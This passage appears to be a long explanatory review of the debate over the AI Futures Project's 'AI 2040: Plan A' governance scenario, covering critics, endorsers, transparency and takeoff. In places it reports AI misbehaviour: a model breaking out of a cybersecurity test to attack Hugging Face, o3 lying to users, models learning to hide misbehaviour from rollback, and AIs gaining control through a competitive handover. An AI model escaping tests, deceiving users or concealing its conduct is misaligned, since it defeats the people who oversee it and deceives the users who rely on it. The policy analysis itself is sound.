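Other readers remarked on the choice to write a story at all. Charlie Bullock, who works on AI law, wrote that he would never stop being amused that Bay Area rationalists (the online community around LessWrong, to which several of the authors have ties) prefer to present policy as "structurally postmodern medium-form fiction writing". In the same comment, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he joked that he wanted to begin his next piece of legislation with a long interactive story about Victorian England. He added that he liked the piece and approved of people thinking about the future in such detail. He said he was only pointing out that it is fiction, which he did not expect the authors to deny. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a blog post from late July, places the scenario "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty".

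Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made a more serious objection, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes. He argued that it is not very hard to design a scenario that quietly favours a particular outcome. He added that such stories mix what is true now, what the writer expects and what the writer wants, and that the amount of detail "can create a false sense of coherence". He cited Ngo in support. The authors replied that events would obviously never follow the plan exactly as written, and that they valued the planning more than the plan.

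Krier is right that specific events usually make a story easier to believe. But each one makes the whole story less likely, since one more thing has to happen. Knowing that the authors give Plan A low odds helps readers correct for this effect.

Larsen defends the scenario format in his post on further work. He argues that most rival proposals are abstract enough to fit many different futures, so nobody can see their trade-offs. He wants other people to write competing scenarios, including ones for plans that might be as good as Plan A. On this view, detail is useful because it gives critics specific claims to criticize.

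One critic replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement with a short alternative story about the years of managed progress between the two halts. In it, an Indian company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, and that the paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the method. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they are worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator make progress, European and American companies have copied the technique, and nobody thinks it is worth a diplomatic fight. The critic concluded that governments could not slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two in this way, and would do better to restrict chips and the machines that make them.

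Although the factor of two is a guess, the counter-story tests a part of the plan that hardly any short summary mentioned. It would have been hard to write against a proposal that only called for "international oversight of AI research". It also shows that the story form can work against those who use it, because a plausible story of failure is about as easy to write as one of success.

Even some people who shared the group's worries could not tell who the scenario was for. One asked in an online discussion of the launch whether it was meant for politicians, who neither know nor care about its more exotic ideas, or for the people who would have to persuade them. Others guessed that politicians' staff would read it, and that a famous scenario gets its authors a hearing in Washington. They also liked the name, because having written "Plan A" may help the group if politicians soon start looking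 for a comprehensive plan.

Alexander's post suggests that the authors had officials in mind. He says they moved the material on dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. He gives two uses for the rest of the plan. The first is as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician who proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining scheme has a vision of the future at least as good as Plan A. He borrows the second from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change comes only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

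Both uses require somebody to describe the plan accurately to people who have not read its 90 pages. A reader who had disliked *AI 2027* but thought this scenario much better wrote *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The reader found the scenario "long and inaccessible to all except the most committed of readers" and mainly blamed the decision not to include an executive summary. The scenario's website lists a "Summary" page in its menu, but the group did not mention it in the launch announcement.

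## Where did Zvi Mowshowitz agree and disagree?

Many of the comments quoted so far come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected dozens of reactions to Plan A on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He publishes at least five long posts a week. Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast interview he recorded with Nathan Labenz on 4 August, describes him as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". His best-known series is a numbered weekly roundup of AI news. In *AI #197*, published on 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that too many big things were happening and he was still behind.

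Mowshowitz published *AI #176 Part 1* on 9 July, the day Plan A came out. He had so much material that week that he split the issue in two. Part 1 covers new models, AI-written prose and a cheating scandal at Brown University, among many other topics, but no item in its table of contents concerns Plan A.

In *AI #176 Part 2*, published on 10 July, Mowshowitz mentioned Plan A only to say that he was not covering it yet. He described it as the follow-up to *AI 2027* and as a positive vision of what people should do. He did not endorse all of its recommendations or predictions, but wrote, "I do endorse reading Plan A and taking it seriously". He sent readers to Scott Alexander's introduction and promised full coverage soon. Part 2 is subtitled "Plan B", but it does not discuss the sabotage strategy that Plan A calls by that name.

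Mowshowitz made nearly all of his argument about the plan in his full coverage, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a separate post that followed after 10 July.

### Worth reading, but not endorsed

Mowshowitz's wording was firmer in the long post. In Part 2 he had declined to endorse all of the plan, which left open the possibility that he endorsed most of it. In the long post he wrote "I am not endorsing Plan A" and added that he was not suggesting anyone enact it as written. He saw many possible problems and a lot more work to do, and he wanted people to do that work and consider the details seriously.

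The authors would agree with Mowshowitz that more work is needed. Larsen wrote the day after the release that there was "lots of work left to do". But *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends adopting its plan, while Mowshowitz would advise a president not to adopt it as it stands.

Mowshowitz takes the plan seriously mainly because he shares its premise. He expects superintelligence soon, thinks that by default "we all probably die", and does not believe any known light-touch measure would help much. He also trusts the forecasters. He found Kokotajlo's early essay *What 2026 Looks Like* remarkably similar to the real 2026, and Ryan Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a ranking of AI forecasters for 2025.

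Mowshowitz's interest in Plan A is conditional on expecting superintelligence soon. He wrote that anyone who does not expect it should oppose the plan and say so plainly, and he considered that a respectable position.

### Growth, the handover and the treatment of AIs

Mowshowitz found the economic forecasts "overly optimistic, but not crazy". In the scenario, growth is fast enough for the United States to pay its people a rapidly rising Citizen's Dividend, an extremely generous universal basic income. Of the critics who questioned how quickly AI would spread through the economy, Mowshowitz thought Richard Ngo made the strongest case. But he agreed with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower growth would hardly change what governments should do.

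That is right about most of the treaty, since inspectors can count chips and governments can hold a common ceiling whether the economy grows by 5 percent a year or by 50. Larsen's case for the data centres in Canada and Mongolia depends more on the boom, and so does the dividend. As Mowshowitz summarises Plan A's case against a total halt, a deal would be unstable unless the world kept moving forward and people received something from it. If the dividend is small, voters have less reason to keep the deal going, and Plan A loses some of its advantage over Plan S.

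In a comment, a reader who works on deploying AI in companies mostly accepted Mowshowitz's timing but doubted that capability turns into economic impact so easily. The reader argued that liability, procurement rules, unwritten know-how and organisational inertia get in the way, and that better models had so far increased the number of people needed to install them. AI might overcome these obstacles itself, but that assumes intelligence can solve problems of trust and liability. New companies built around AI might displace the old ones, but such changes have historically taken decades.

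Mowshowitz argued that with sufficiently advanced AI, slow diffusion would not remain an issue for long. A reader asked how long that would be. The question is hard for him because the scenario's boom is well under way years before AI matches the top human experts. His argument is about AI at the limit of its capabilities, so it does not support a boom that starts well before then.

On the handover, Mowshowitz differs from the story more than from the people who wrote it, since they too would prefer a slower one.

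Mowshowitz disagrees more substantially with Plan A about alignment. He thinks it treats alignment as a technical problem and a problem of control, in which people have to build AIs they can trust. He is interested in what he calls cooperative alignment, the idea that whether AIs cooperate with people depends largely on how people treat them. Plan A considers this only when discussing deals with AIs that are already misaligned. Mowshowitz would also ask how treating AIs well could help produce aligned ones in the first place. He worries that some of the plan's measures seem to reward misaligned AIs more than aligned ones.

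Mowshowitz did not think this spoiled the scenario. If cooperation turned out to work better, people could adopt it during the slowdown without changing the main strategy. But he thought it would be a serious mistake to keep the authors' attitude in practice.

John Wittle, a commenter Mowshowitz quotes, went further and complained that people in the story treat AIs as hostile adversaries to the very end, yet the AIs cooperate anyway. He called this fantasy, arguing that no moral agent cooperates with someone who keeps defecting against it. He found a great deal about whether AIs are trustworthy but nothing about whether people are trustworthy to AIs.

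Mowshowitz shared Wittle's concern but not the reasoning behind it. Wittle was thinking in terms of game theory, where each side responds to what the other does. Mowshowitz replied that people have no leverage after the handover, so whether they cooperate no longer matters to the AIs. He considered the remaining question one of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, but did not explain his view of it in the post.

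Mowshowitz told Labenz in his Cognitive Revolution interview that as Anthropic's Claude models become more advanced, their decisions seem to fit functional decision theory more and causal decision theory less. A causal decision-maker picks the act with the best consequences from now on, so it has no reason to keep a promise to someone who can no longer reward or punish it. A functional decision-maker chooses as if it were setting the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in other people's predictions of it. It may keep the promise, because nobody would have made the bargain with an agent they expected to break it. If superintelligent AIs reasoned like this, how people treated them in the 2030s could still matter in the 2040s. But a pattern in the published test results of today's models is weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do once it had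 real authority.

Mowshowitz also does not want developers to give up control. In the same interview, he defended restoring an earlier version of a model when developers find that the current one is badly misaligned. He accepted that this teaches models to hide their misbehaviour, but thought it was worth doing anyway.

### Ten objections

Mowshowitz first gives the objection that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to slow it down. He calls this the strongest and loudest objection, "and in some ways the best one". He then lists ten others, warning that he has not tried to phrase them as their supporters would.

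| Objection | Mowshowitz's short reply |
|---|---|
| 1. America would never do it | Not with that attitude; if it is true, find an alternative |
| 2. China would never do it | The same |
| 3. The scenario ignores the race with China, or makes too much of it | It has roughly the right amount |
| 4. The plan is too fast, or far too slow | Slower would be better if it is achievable |
| 5. Markets will handle alignment, so the plan is unnecessary | People who think so should oppose the plan, but they are wrong |
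| 6. The plan has real costs, and controls on compute lead to dictatorship | Big problems often have real costs, and such controls are not dictatorship |
| 7. The plan would fail, and the world needs a full pause | A strong objection that deserves debate |
| 8. The economic projections are far too optimistic | Somewhat, but the plan survives weaker growth |
| 9. The scenario mixes prediction with aspiration | Scenarios do this, and the authors did their best |
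| 10. Unlikely things happen in it | A scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely |

Most of these replies are short versions of arguments he makes later in the post. He calls only the seventh objection "strong" in the list, although he largely concedes the eighth, which concerns the growth forecasts. Governments could still sign the deal if those forecasts are wrong and expect a smaller boom, but they should sign a different deal if the seventh objection is right.

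Mowshowitz's replies to the first two objections do not dispute that Plan A is unlikely. He tells critics who think the governments would refuse the plan that they should look for a better one, which is reasonable advice but does not make Plan A any likelier. His better argument is that the US government's recent response to Anthropic's Mythos model would also have sounded far-fetched a few months earlier.

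The list is not complete. Mowshowitz noticed that a large share of the responses readers had sent him fitted none of the ten.

### Too fast for some, too slow for others

Mowshowitz remarks below the list that many of the objections are symmetrical, which he calls "a sign that the scenario is doing something right". The third and fourth each contain a pair of opposite complaints, and the fifth and seventh contradict each other, since one group thinks the plan is unnecessary and another thinks it is too weak. The other six have no opposites on the list. Nobody on it complains that China would be too eager to sign or that the growth figures are too low, so the symmetry gives no reassurance about the politics or the economics.

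Even where the complaints do point in opposite directions, they are weak evidence that Plan A strikes the right balance, because any proposal between a ban and no rules at all will annoy people at both ends, whether it is a pause of six months or of fifty years. Opposite complaints would mean more if the critics agreed about the facts and differed only in how cautious they were. But many of those who want no slowdown think superintelligence is far away or alignment is easy, while those who want a full stop think superintelligence is close and alignment is very hard. Plan A would be a serious mistake if the first group is right, as Mowshowitz himself says, and it might well fail if the second group is. A middle course can still be a sensible choice for someone who does not know which group to believe, but that argument rests on uncertainty about the facts and does not depend on the complaints.

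Mowshowitz's reply to the fourth objection also undercuts the argument. He thinks a slower plan would be better if governments could achieve it, so he sides with one set of critics on pace. He accepts the plan's speed as a political limit, not as the right balance.

In a comment on Mowshowitz's Part 2, a reader listed problems with Plan A and wrote that "reality does not grade on a curve." The reader added that humanity was "still toast" if this was the best plan available.

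### Who steers?

Mowshowitz thought many objections to Plan A had little to do with its details. He thought they came from a fear that if people can collectively direct the development of AI, somebody will hold that power and abuse it.

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz first considers whether governments, private people and organisations, or nobody will steer events. If nobody does, he says, competition will push people to hand more and more work and authority to AIs, because anyone who holds back will lose to someone who does not. AIs will end up in charge without deception or violence, and their goals and deals with one another will then determine the future. Mowshowitz calls this "the good version", but he does not think people could undo it or survive it for long. He grants that a mostly hands-off approach has worked well in the past, though he says that even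 this took a good deal of steering.

He had described the same pressure in Part 2 when he discussed "tool AI", meaning systems that follow instructions and do not act on their own. He expected more independent systems to outcompete them, so tool AI would need global coordination to shut down the competition beyond a narrow window.

By August he was calling this choice "pick your poison". If a single group controls advanced AI, he told Labenz, it does not have to race a more ruthless rival, and it can keep some areas of life out of AI's hands. But then a particular group of people makes the decisions, whereas without that control nobody does. "None of these decisions are good," he said. "All of them sound terrifying." He thought people tend to choose according to the danger they understand. Those who understand the danger of concentrated power reject it and hope that superintelligence is not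 real, without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to the other problem.

He also denied that alignment alone would be enough. He argued that a 95 percent chance of aligning AI would put the chance of doom at 5 percent at least, and possibly higher, because superintelligent systems that obey their owners could still compete for resources until people had no power left.

This is a good argument against someone who expects superintelligence soon and rejects every form of control, but it does not establish that Plan A is the right form. Mowshowitz himself suggested much lighter measures in August. He would hold developers strictly liable, perhaps even criminally, when an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally. He would also waive antitrust law so that AI companies could test one another's models and make safety agreements. A critic could support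 both measures and still oppose letting the US and Chinese governments control the world's supply of chips.

The argument also depends on how quickly people would hand over authority to AIs. The liability rules and organisational habits that might slow the economic boom would also slow the handover, and Mowshowitz already thinks the forecast boom is too large. In the interview he offered some evidence that competition favours capability over good behaviour. He said that OpenAI's o3 model lied to its users, who kept using it because it was the smartest reasoning model available. That is evidence of what customers will tolerate in a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that company boards or ministries would let an AI overrule them.

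Plan A does not remove the competitive pressure either. Dozens of companies would be competing under the common ceiling, which limits how capable AIs become but not how many decisions people leave to them. The reader who commented beneath Part 2 objected that the scenario creates the conditions for people to lose control and then assumes that democracy survives. People in the story rely so heavily on AI advisers that they could not correct course if the advisers turned out to be misaligned. The plan does give people extra years to find out whether their AIs deserve authority before they hand it over permanently.

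### His position in August

In his interview with Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz said that even if people did everything basically right, the odds of a bad outcome would remain large without a "reasonably unprecedented" degree of cooperation between countries. He disagreed with Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had written the day before the recording that things would probably go extraordinarily well "with even moderate prudence". Mowshowitz's view is close to the central claim of Plan A, but he still did not adopt the plan or reverse his July verdict.

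Labenz asked Mowshowitz when he would start advocating a global pause. Mowshowitz named large-scale automation of AI research leading to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His other condition was a biological or cyber threat that nobody could beat by releasing a better model first. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the first condition would probably be met by the end of 2028. A pause that began then would be late, because the devices for monitoring data centres take time to build. Mowshowitz's suggestions for immediate steps partly address this problem. He wanted American companies to open the same channels to China after the antitrust waiver, and work to start on the physical groundwork for monitoring and verification.

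Mowshowitz had also specified that a slowdown should limit training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models. Delaying public releases, he argued, would widen the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones everyone else can see. He feared the internal models most because they could automate AI research, with each model training the next in a cycle that might shrink from a month to a week. Plan A also proposes limits on training, and it would use research transparency to narrow the same gap.

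One remark in the August interview is harder to reconcile with his July assessment. An OpenAI model had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz was surprised that the test environment had internet access and that nobody had checked on it for a week. He concluded that a plan which cannot survive ordinary human error is "insufficiently foolproof because of all the fools". In July he had judged that Plan A had some room to recover from failures and needed good fortune, "but not maximal amounts". The August standard is harder for Plan A to meet, because the plan needs two rival governments to run inspections competently for a decade.

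## Who endorsed the plan, and what did they endorse?

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reprints more than a dozen short recommendations from people who liked the plan, though he did not endorse it himself. His list mixes three people who helped write the plan with readers who had no known part in writing it. Some of the people listed want governments to attempt the plan or something like it, while others only want people to read it.

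### Authors and contributors

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's six authors, called it a good plan, or at least "the best plan anyone's written up". His endorsement could be mistaken for an outside expert's because the AI Futures Project does not list him among its staff.

Greenblatt also thinks Plan A would help if governments carried out only some of it or did it badly. In his view, similar proposals would still be good, a poor version could develop into a better one, and the core measures of verification and very strong transparency would help a lot. If he is right, the low odds that Plan A gives for its own adoption matter less, because a government that rejects the whole plan may still accept some of it.

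The group's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) partly supports him, since it describes two weaker forms of transparency that are still consistent with Plan A. But some parts of the plan are safe only in combination. If companies published their research before inspectors had found the world's chips, secret projects would get better algorithms and still have the hardware to run them, and nobody could take the research back. A government that wanted to start small would do better to count chips first.

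Scott Alexander counts as a contributor, although he is neither on the staff nor a listed author. He says in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario includes some of his writing, though less than *AI 2027* did. The team left his name off partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely, "with less PR blowback". He also says he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology that Plan A needs.

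The minimum standard that Alexander sets for rival proposals, which he calls a floor, was Kokotajlo's idea. Alexander's own enthusiasm is more personal. For a year or two he had been close to despair, because the only options seemed to be an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or an attempt to stop technological progress, which he considers historically one of the worst possible bets. Plan A seemed to offer an alternative, because if AI is as powerful as the group expects, even a slowed-down version would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. He promises accelerationists who hope for a cancer cure by 2050 that they will have it by 2035. In the scenario, the citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation.

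A job retraining scheme looks weak compared with $1.6 million a year for everyone, as almost any ordinary policy would, but it can do some good without a treaty with China or an economic boom. A proposal can therefore fall far below Alexander's floor and still be the better choice. He accepts that his case depends on the forecast, and writes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters".

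Staff at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, also worked on the project for months. One of them, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, called the result a "truly tremendous contribution" to AI policy, but added that they had seen better plans, though none written up in such detail. They preferred either a long halt or a variant that reverses the scenario's approach by tightly restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms keep improving, but more slowly. They thought the chip restrictions alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

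### Early reviewers

The blogger Andy Masley, who disclosed that he had been an early reviewer, called the scenario the clearest concrete description of what the world could look like if AI progresses extremely fast, alignment is currently very difficult, AI can readily replace human labour and other human inputs in the economy, and governments handle things well globally. He said he has "zero clue" whether any of these assumptions is true.

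Masley was surprised at how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions once he granted the assumptions. He spent a long time looking into the scenario's account of how data centres would reshape the world's energy system. His praise is for the reasoning, so someone who rejects all four assumptions could still agree with it. The praise has some value because a reviewer who is not committed to the premises is well placed to notice when a conclusion does not follow from them.

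Reviewing a draft did not commit anyone to approving of the result, as Richard Ngo's later critique showed.

### Readers with no known part in it

Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, said he at first dismissed the plan as unrealistic because he thought too many unlikely things had to go right. He later decided that the obvious explanation was that the problem is very hard and that this is the "sota plan" (state of the art). He called it a good plan and hoped for much more work of this kind, especially from the people determined to build AI as capable as humans. Tyler John, who is working on verification technology, replied that he had the same reaction and still wanted "more nimble plans".

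Hobbhahn's two views are compatible, because the best available plan can still be unlikely to succeed. The authors' estimates suggest that Plan A is unlikely to succeed. Multiplying their 3 to 15 percent odds of adoption by Lifland's 42 percent chance of a great future gives roughly a 1 to 6 percent chance of reaching a great future through Plan A.

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, did not agree with everything in the plan but found it "very thoughtful". He loved its push for transparency and diffusion, which he contrasted with an idea of safety in which companies lock down information and only laboratories, governments and chosen partners can use the leading models. In his comment, he did not mention the slowdown, the deal with China or the control of chips. He was speaking for himself. OpenAI would lose a great deal from the transparency he praised, because it would have to publish the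 research that gives it an advantage over its rivals.

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, called the work the best summary of the range of possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. His praise was for the comparison of Plans A, B, C, D and S, and doesn't show that he preferred Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, said he had never seen a better concrete vision of a positive future, but he doubted the plan would work as written. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also had serious doubts but wanted to "cut some slack to people who are trying".

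### Cotra's case for open research

Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she describes Plan A as the most comprehensive vision of how things could go really well if superintelligence is near and alignment is very difficult. But she argues at length for only one part of the plan, total research transparency, which she calls the plan's "beating heart".

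Cotra's argument draws on the months she had just spent running METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the danger of AI companies losing control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing that it was obviously connected to misalignment. It could ask whether a model did its thinking in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have revealed dangers that nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any doors that might be unlocked.

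The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could decide what to redact. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything it had learned. When the group could finally talk to more of its peers, they raised many new considerations. In a related exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences from the inside and had to hide how it was going from his manager.

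With total research transparency, outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and could discuss them with anyone from the first day. Rules could also be simpler, because rival researchers could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of a vague principle.

This is good first-hand evidence that voluntary disclosure works badly, but weaker evidence that everyone needs to see everything, because inspectors with a legal right to enter the laboratories could also ask open-ended questions. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares these options and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

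| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; others may get redacted reports | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | about 14% |

Under total research transparency, anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments with the same access as the companies' researchers. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would protect the model weights, and a public database would keep a copy of everything sent out.

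The AI Futures Project makes an argument for full publication that Cotra does not. A company that develops neuralese in secret gains an advantage, and then has a reason to persuade regulators that neuralese is safer than it sounds. If publication lets rivals copy the method at once, the company has little reason to develop it. Confidential audits would not change that incentive.

Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She does not discuss what the AI Futures Project considers the main drawback, which is that published algorithms would help secret projects. The group accepts this drawback because it fears bad regulation more. Its table also suggests that secrecy would achieve little unless governments were willing to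 confine researchers to the site, since about half of the progress would leak even under the filtered arrangement.

Cotra thinks governments will most likely have to settle for a more limited system than she wants, one built on outside auditors, which she calls "Plan A- or B+". Developing such a system is the job of her employer, METR, so her fallback favours METR, but her first choice would make its special access much less important.

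### McCluskey's doubts about the details

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, endorsed more of the plan than Cotra did. He largely agreed with its advice and spent most of his review on what he called small doubts. He already held similar views before reading the scenario, and had analysed the financial costs of a similar pause, which he expects fairly competent governments to choose.

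McCluskey had substantial doubts, including about the limits on robots. The scenario restricts robots as well as chips, and lets production of both grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. McCluskey expected permits to cost more and thought the robot limits would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-capita limit would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on existing numbers because it would preserve that lead. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

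He suggested leaving robots out of the original deal and returning to them a year or two later. He did not want to wait until 2032, because his median forecast for a large shock to employment is 2031. In the end he was unsure whether an international limit on robots was worth pursuing at all. Greenblatt's point about partial adoption applies here, since inspectors can count chips without an agreement on robots.

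McCluskey also noted that the scenario relies heavily on lie detection. AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037, but people are already trying to make deals with misaligned AIs in 2035, and he asked why anyone should expect those AIs to keep their word. He put the chance that reliable lie detection arrives in time at about 70 percent. Even then, an AI that wrongly believed it was aligned could pass the test, because it would be saying what it believed. This is a serious problem for a plan that ends with people giving AIs permanent authority.

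He was also about 70 percent confident that Plan A would produce many roughly equal AIs rather than one dominant system. If the two questions are independent, his estimates imply only about even odds that the plan gets both right. He still endorsed the plan because he was comparing it with the alternatives. He thought a total halt would be less politically stable and would slow some of the more promising safety research. He also leaned towards thinking alignment is modestly easier than the authors believe.

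McCluskey was more cautious than Cotra about research transparency. He called it a great goal provided that governments can suppress secret projects, and said he had become more nervous about whether they can. Estimates of this depend heavily on guesses about how much compute a secret project would need. The AI Futures Project writes in *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) that many of its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and that it remains substantially uncertain.

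### The best plan in a small field

Eli Tyre, also on Mowshowitz's list, called Plan A his current best guess at what the world should do, "mainly because there are so few serious contenders" that engage with the details. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the plan was by no means perfect but that he would love to see critics offer a stronger alternative, which he thought would be hard.

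Ranking first among so few plans is a modest distinction. There are few partly because they take so long to write. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on Plan A, with months of help from Lightcone. Few other organisations have tried anything similar, and those that haven't might still be able to produce a better plan.

The plan's detail deserves credit. The scenario was specific enough to be wrong, so Masley could search it for holes and McCluskey could find the problem with robot permits. A vaguer plan might have drawn fewer complaints without being any better.

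Detail is a poor basis for ranking the options. In the discussion of the launch, one commenter suggested that about five plans could compete with the scenario's version, including the Lightcone contributor's variant with fewer chips. MIRI has proposed something close to a shutdown of large-scale AI research. Plan S, the scenario's own version of a shutdown, is less developed than Plan A because its writer chose to spend less time on it. He told readers that he had covered the alternatives in less detail and let their stories trail off. A reader who finds Plan A more convincing than Plan S may be responding to that difference in effort.

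A government deciding whether to adopt Plan A would also need to know whether it is better than what would happen otherwise, not just whether it is better than other documents. Lifland's estimates address this, but he co-wrote the plan, and Hobbhahn, Barak, Tyre and Adler did not offer estimates. Their comments are a good reason to use Plan A as the starting point for a better plan. Lifland seems to want that too, since he said when announcing the scenario that he hoped it would lead other people to write alternatives.

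## Is superintelligence close enough to justify the plan?

Many who endorsed Plan A expect superintelligence within about ten years, while many of its harshest critics do not. Most other arguments about the plan depend on this disagreement, because few people would let two governments control the world's chip supply to prevent something they think will never happen. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz observes that most of those who equate controls on computing power with dictatorship also doubt that superintelligence is coming.

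Séb Krier of Google DeepMind instead thinks reactions depend less on how capable people expect AI to become than on whether they most fear AIs, companies or governments taking too much power. Fear of governments clearly matters, but one prominent critic who considers the plan authoritarian, the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam, said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AIs with a plausible will to act against society.

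### Two intuitions about intelligence

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found the scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who do not. Each side holds its view as a deep intuition and can hardly believe the other is serious, so they rarely have a useful discussion.

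Mowshowitz respected this answer and could not refute it. He believes that a sufficiently advanced AI could do everything, for practical purposes, but admits he has not found an argument that persuades people who think otherwise.

Much of Plan A would matter even if Lee is right. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI agents running continuously in 2033 at 20 times human speed. That equals the working hours of about 5 billion full-time employees, more than the world's workforce. So many agents could upend the labour market even if none were cleverer than a good professional. Lee's doubt matters more in 2035, when the Consortium halts progress because nobody could contain a superintelligence. If intelligence beyond the human level brings only limited extra power, guards, narrow network connections and rival AIs might continue to contain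 advanced AI, and a five-year halt would gain less safety than Plan A's authors expect.

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, asked why people had not learned from the failed prediction about radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did, but hospitals still employ them. Mowshowitz replied with little more than a sigh, though he appreciated Saxe's directness.

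Kokotajlo answered this kind of scepticism more fully in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said that people had predicted for years that deep learning was about to stall, and had nearly always been wrong about the specific obstacles they named. Critics had doubted that AI could reason about causes, use common sense or act autonomously, but it overcame each limit within a couple of years. He thought the most plausible remaining obstacle was that AI needs far more examples than people do to learn a new task. But he doubted that this would hold up the automation of AI research, because companies can record thousands of employees at work and let hundreds of thousands of agents try experiments. Successful experiments are fairly easy to identify because they produce models that perform better.

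Kokotajlo is right that AI kept gaining abilities critics said it lacked, and Saxe is right that radiologists kept their jobs. Kokotajlo's history is the better guide to whether AI will take over AI research, because a company can use its own models for research without getting a medical licence or persuading a hospital to buy them. Saxe's history is more useful for predicting how soon people outside AI companies will notice the change.

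### Could AI research speed itself up?

Naam's objection is more technical. He wants to see a believable model of how a "software only singularity" is possible, where AI systems improve AI through better algorithms alone, without more chips. He thinks this is improbable because returns in AI diminish steeply, following a power law. Under a power law, each equal proportional improvement requires multiplying resources by the same factor. For example, if a model's error falls with the 0.05 power of the computing used to train it, each tenfold increase in computing removes only about 11 percent of the remaining error.

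Diminishing returns to research do not by themselves determine whether an intelligence explosion happens, because the number of AI researchers would also grow. Suppose that whenever AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If every doubling in efficiency takes three times as much research as the one before, each will last 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress will keep slowing. If every doubling takes only 1.5 times as much research, returns still diminish, but each doubling will last three quarters as long as the last, and progress will accelerate. If the first doubling took four months, the entire series would fit into sixteen months, unless something else stopped it first.

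Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. Progress depends on both research talent and computing power, and nobody has seen what happens when there is far more talent than computing power to test ideas. He thinks self-improvement could fizzle out completely or "go vertical".

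The AI Futures Project has built the kind of model that Naam asked for. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. It put the automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before automation was complete. This brought the group closer to Naam's view. By July 2026, however, Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of all AI research was the end of 2028, so the group's forecasts had apparently moved earlier again within eight months. Such large changes in so short a time give both sides little reason to be confident in their timelines.

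Mowshowitz suspected that no model would ever satisfy Naam and that sceptics would keep raising their standard of proof. That complaint does not answer Naam's argument, but Mowshowitz also had a better reply. He argued that the takeoff in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* relies on companies adding chips as well as improving software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. AI could therefore improve very quickly even if better algorithms alone would not be enough. But a takeoff that needs more factories and power stations would be slower and easier to see coming, which gives governments less reason to act before they have clear evidence.

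### Buterin's two worlds

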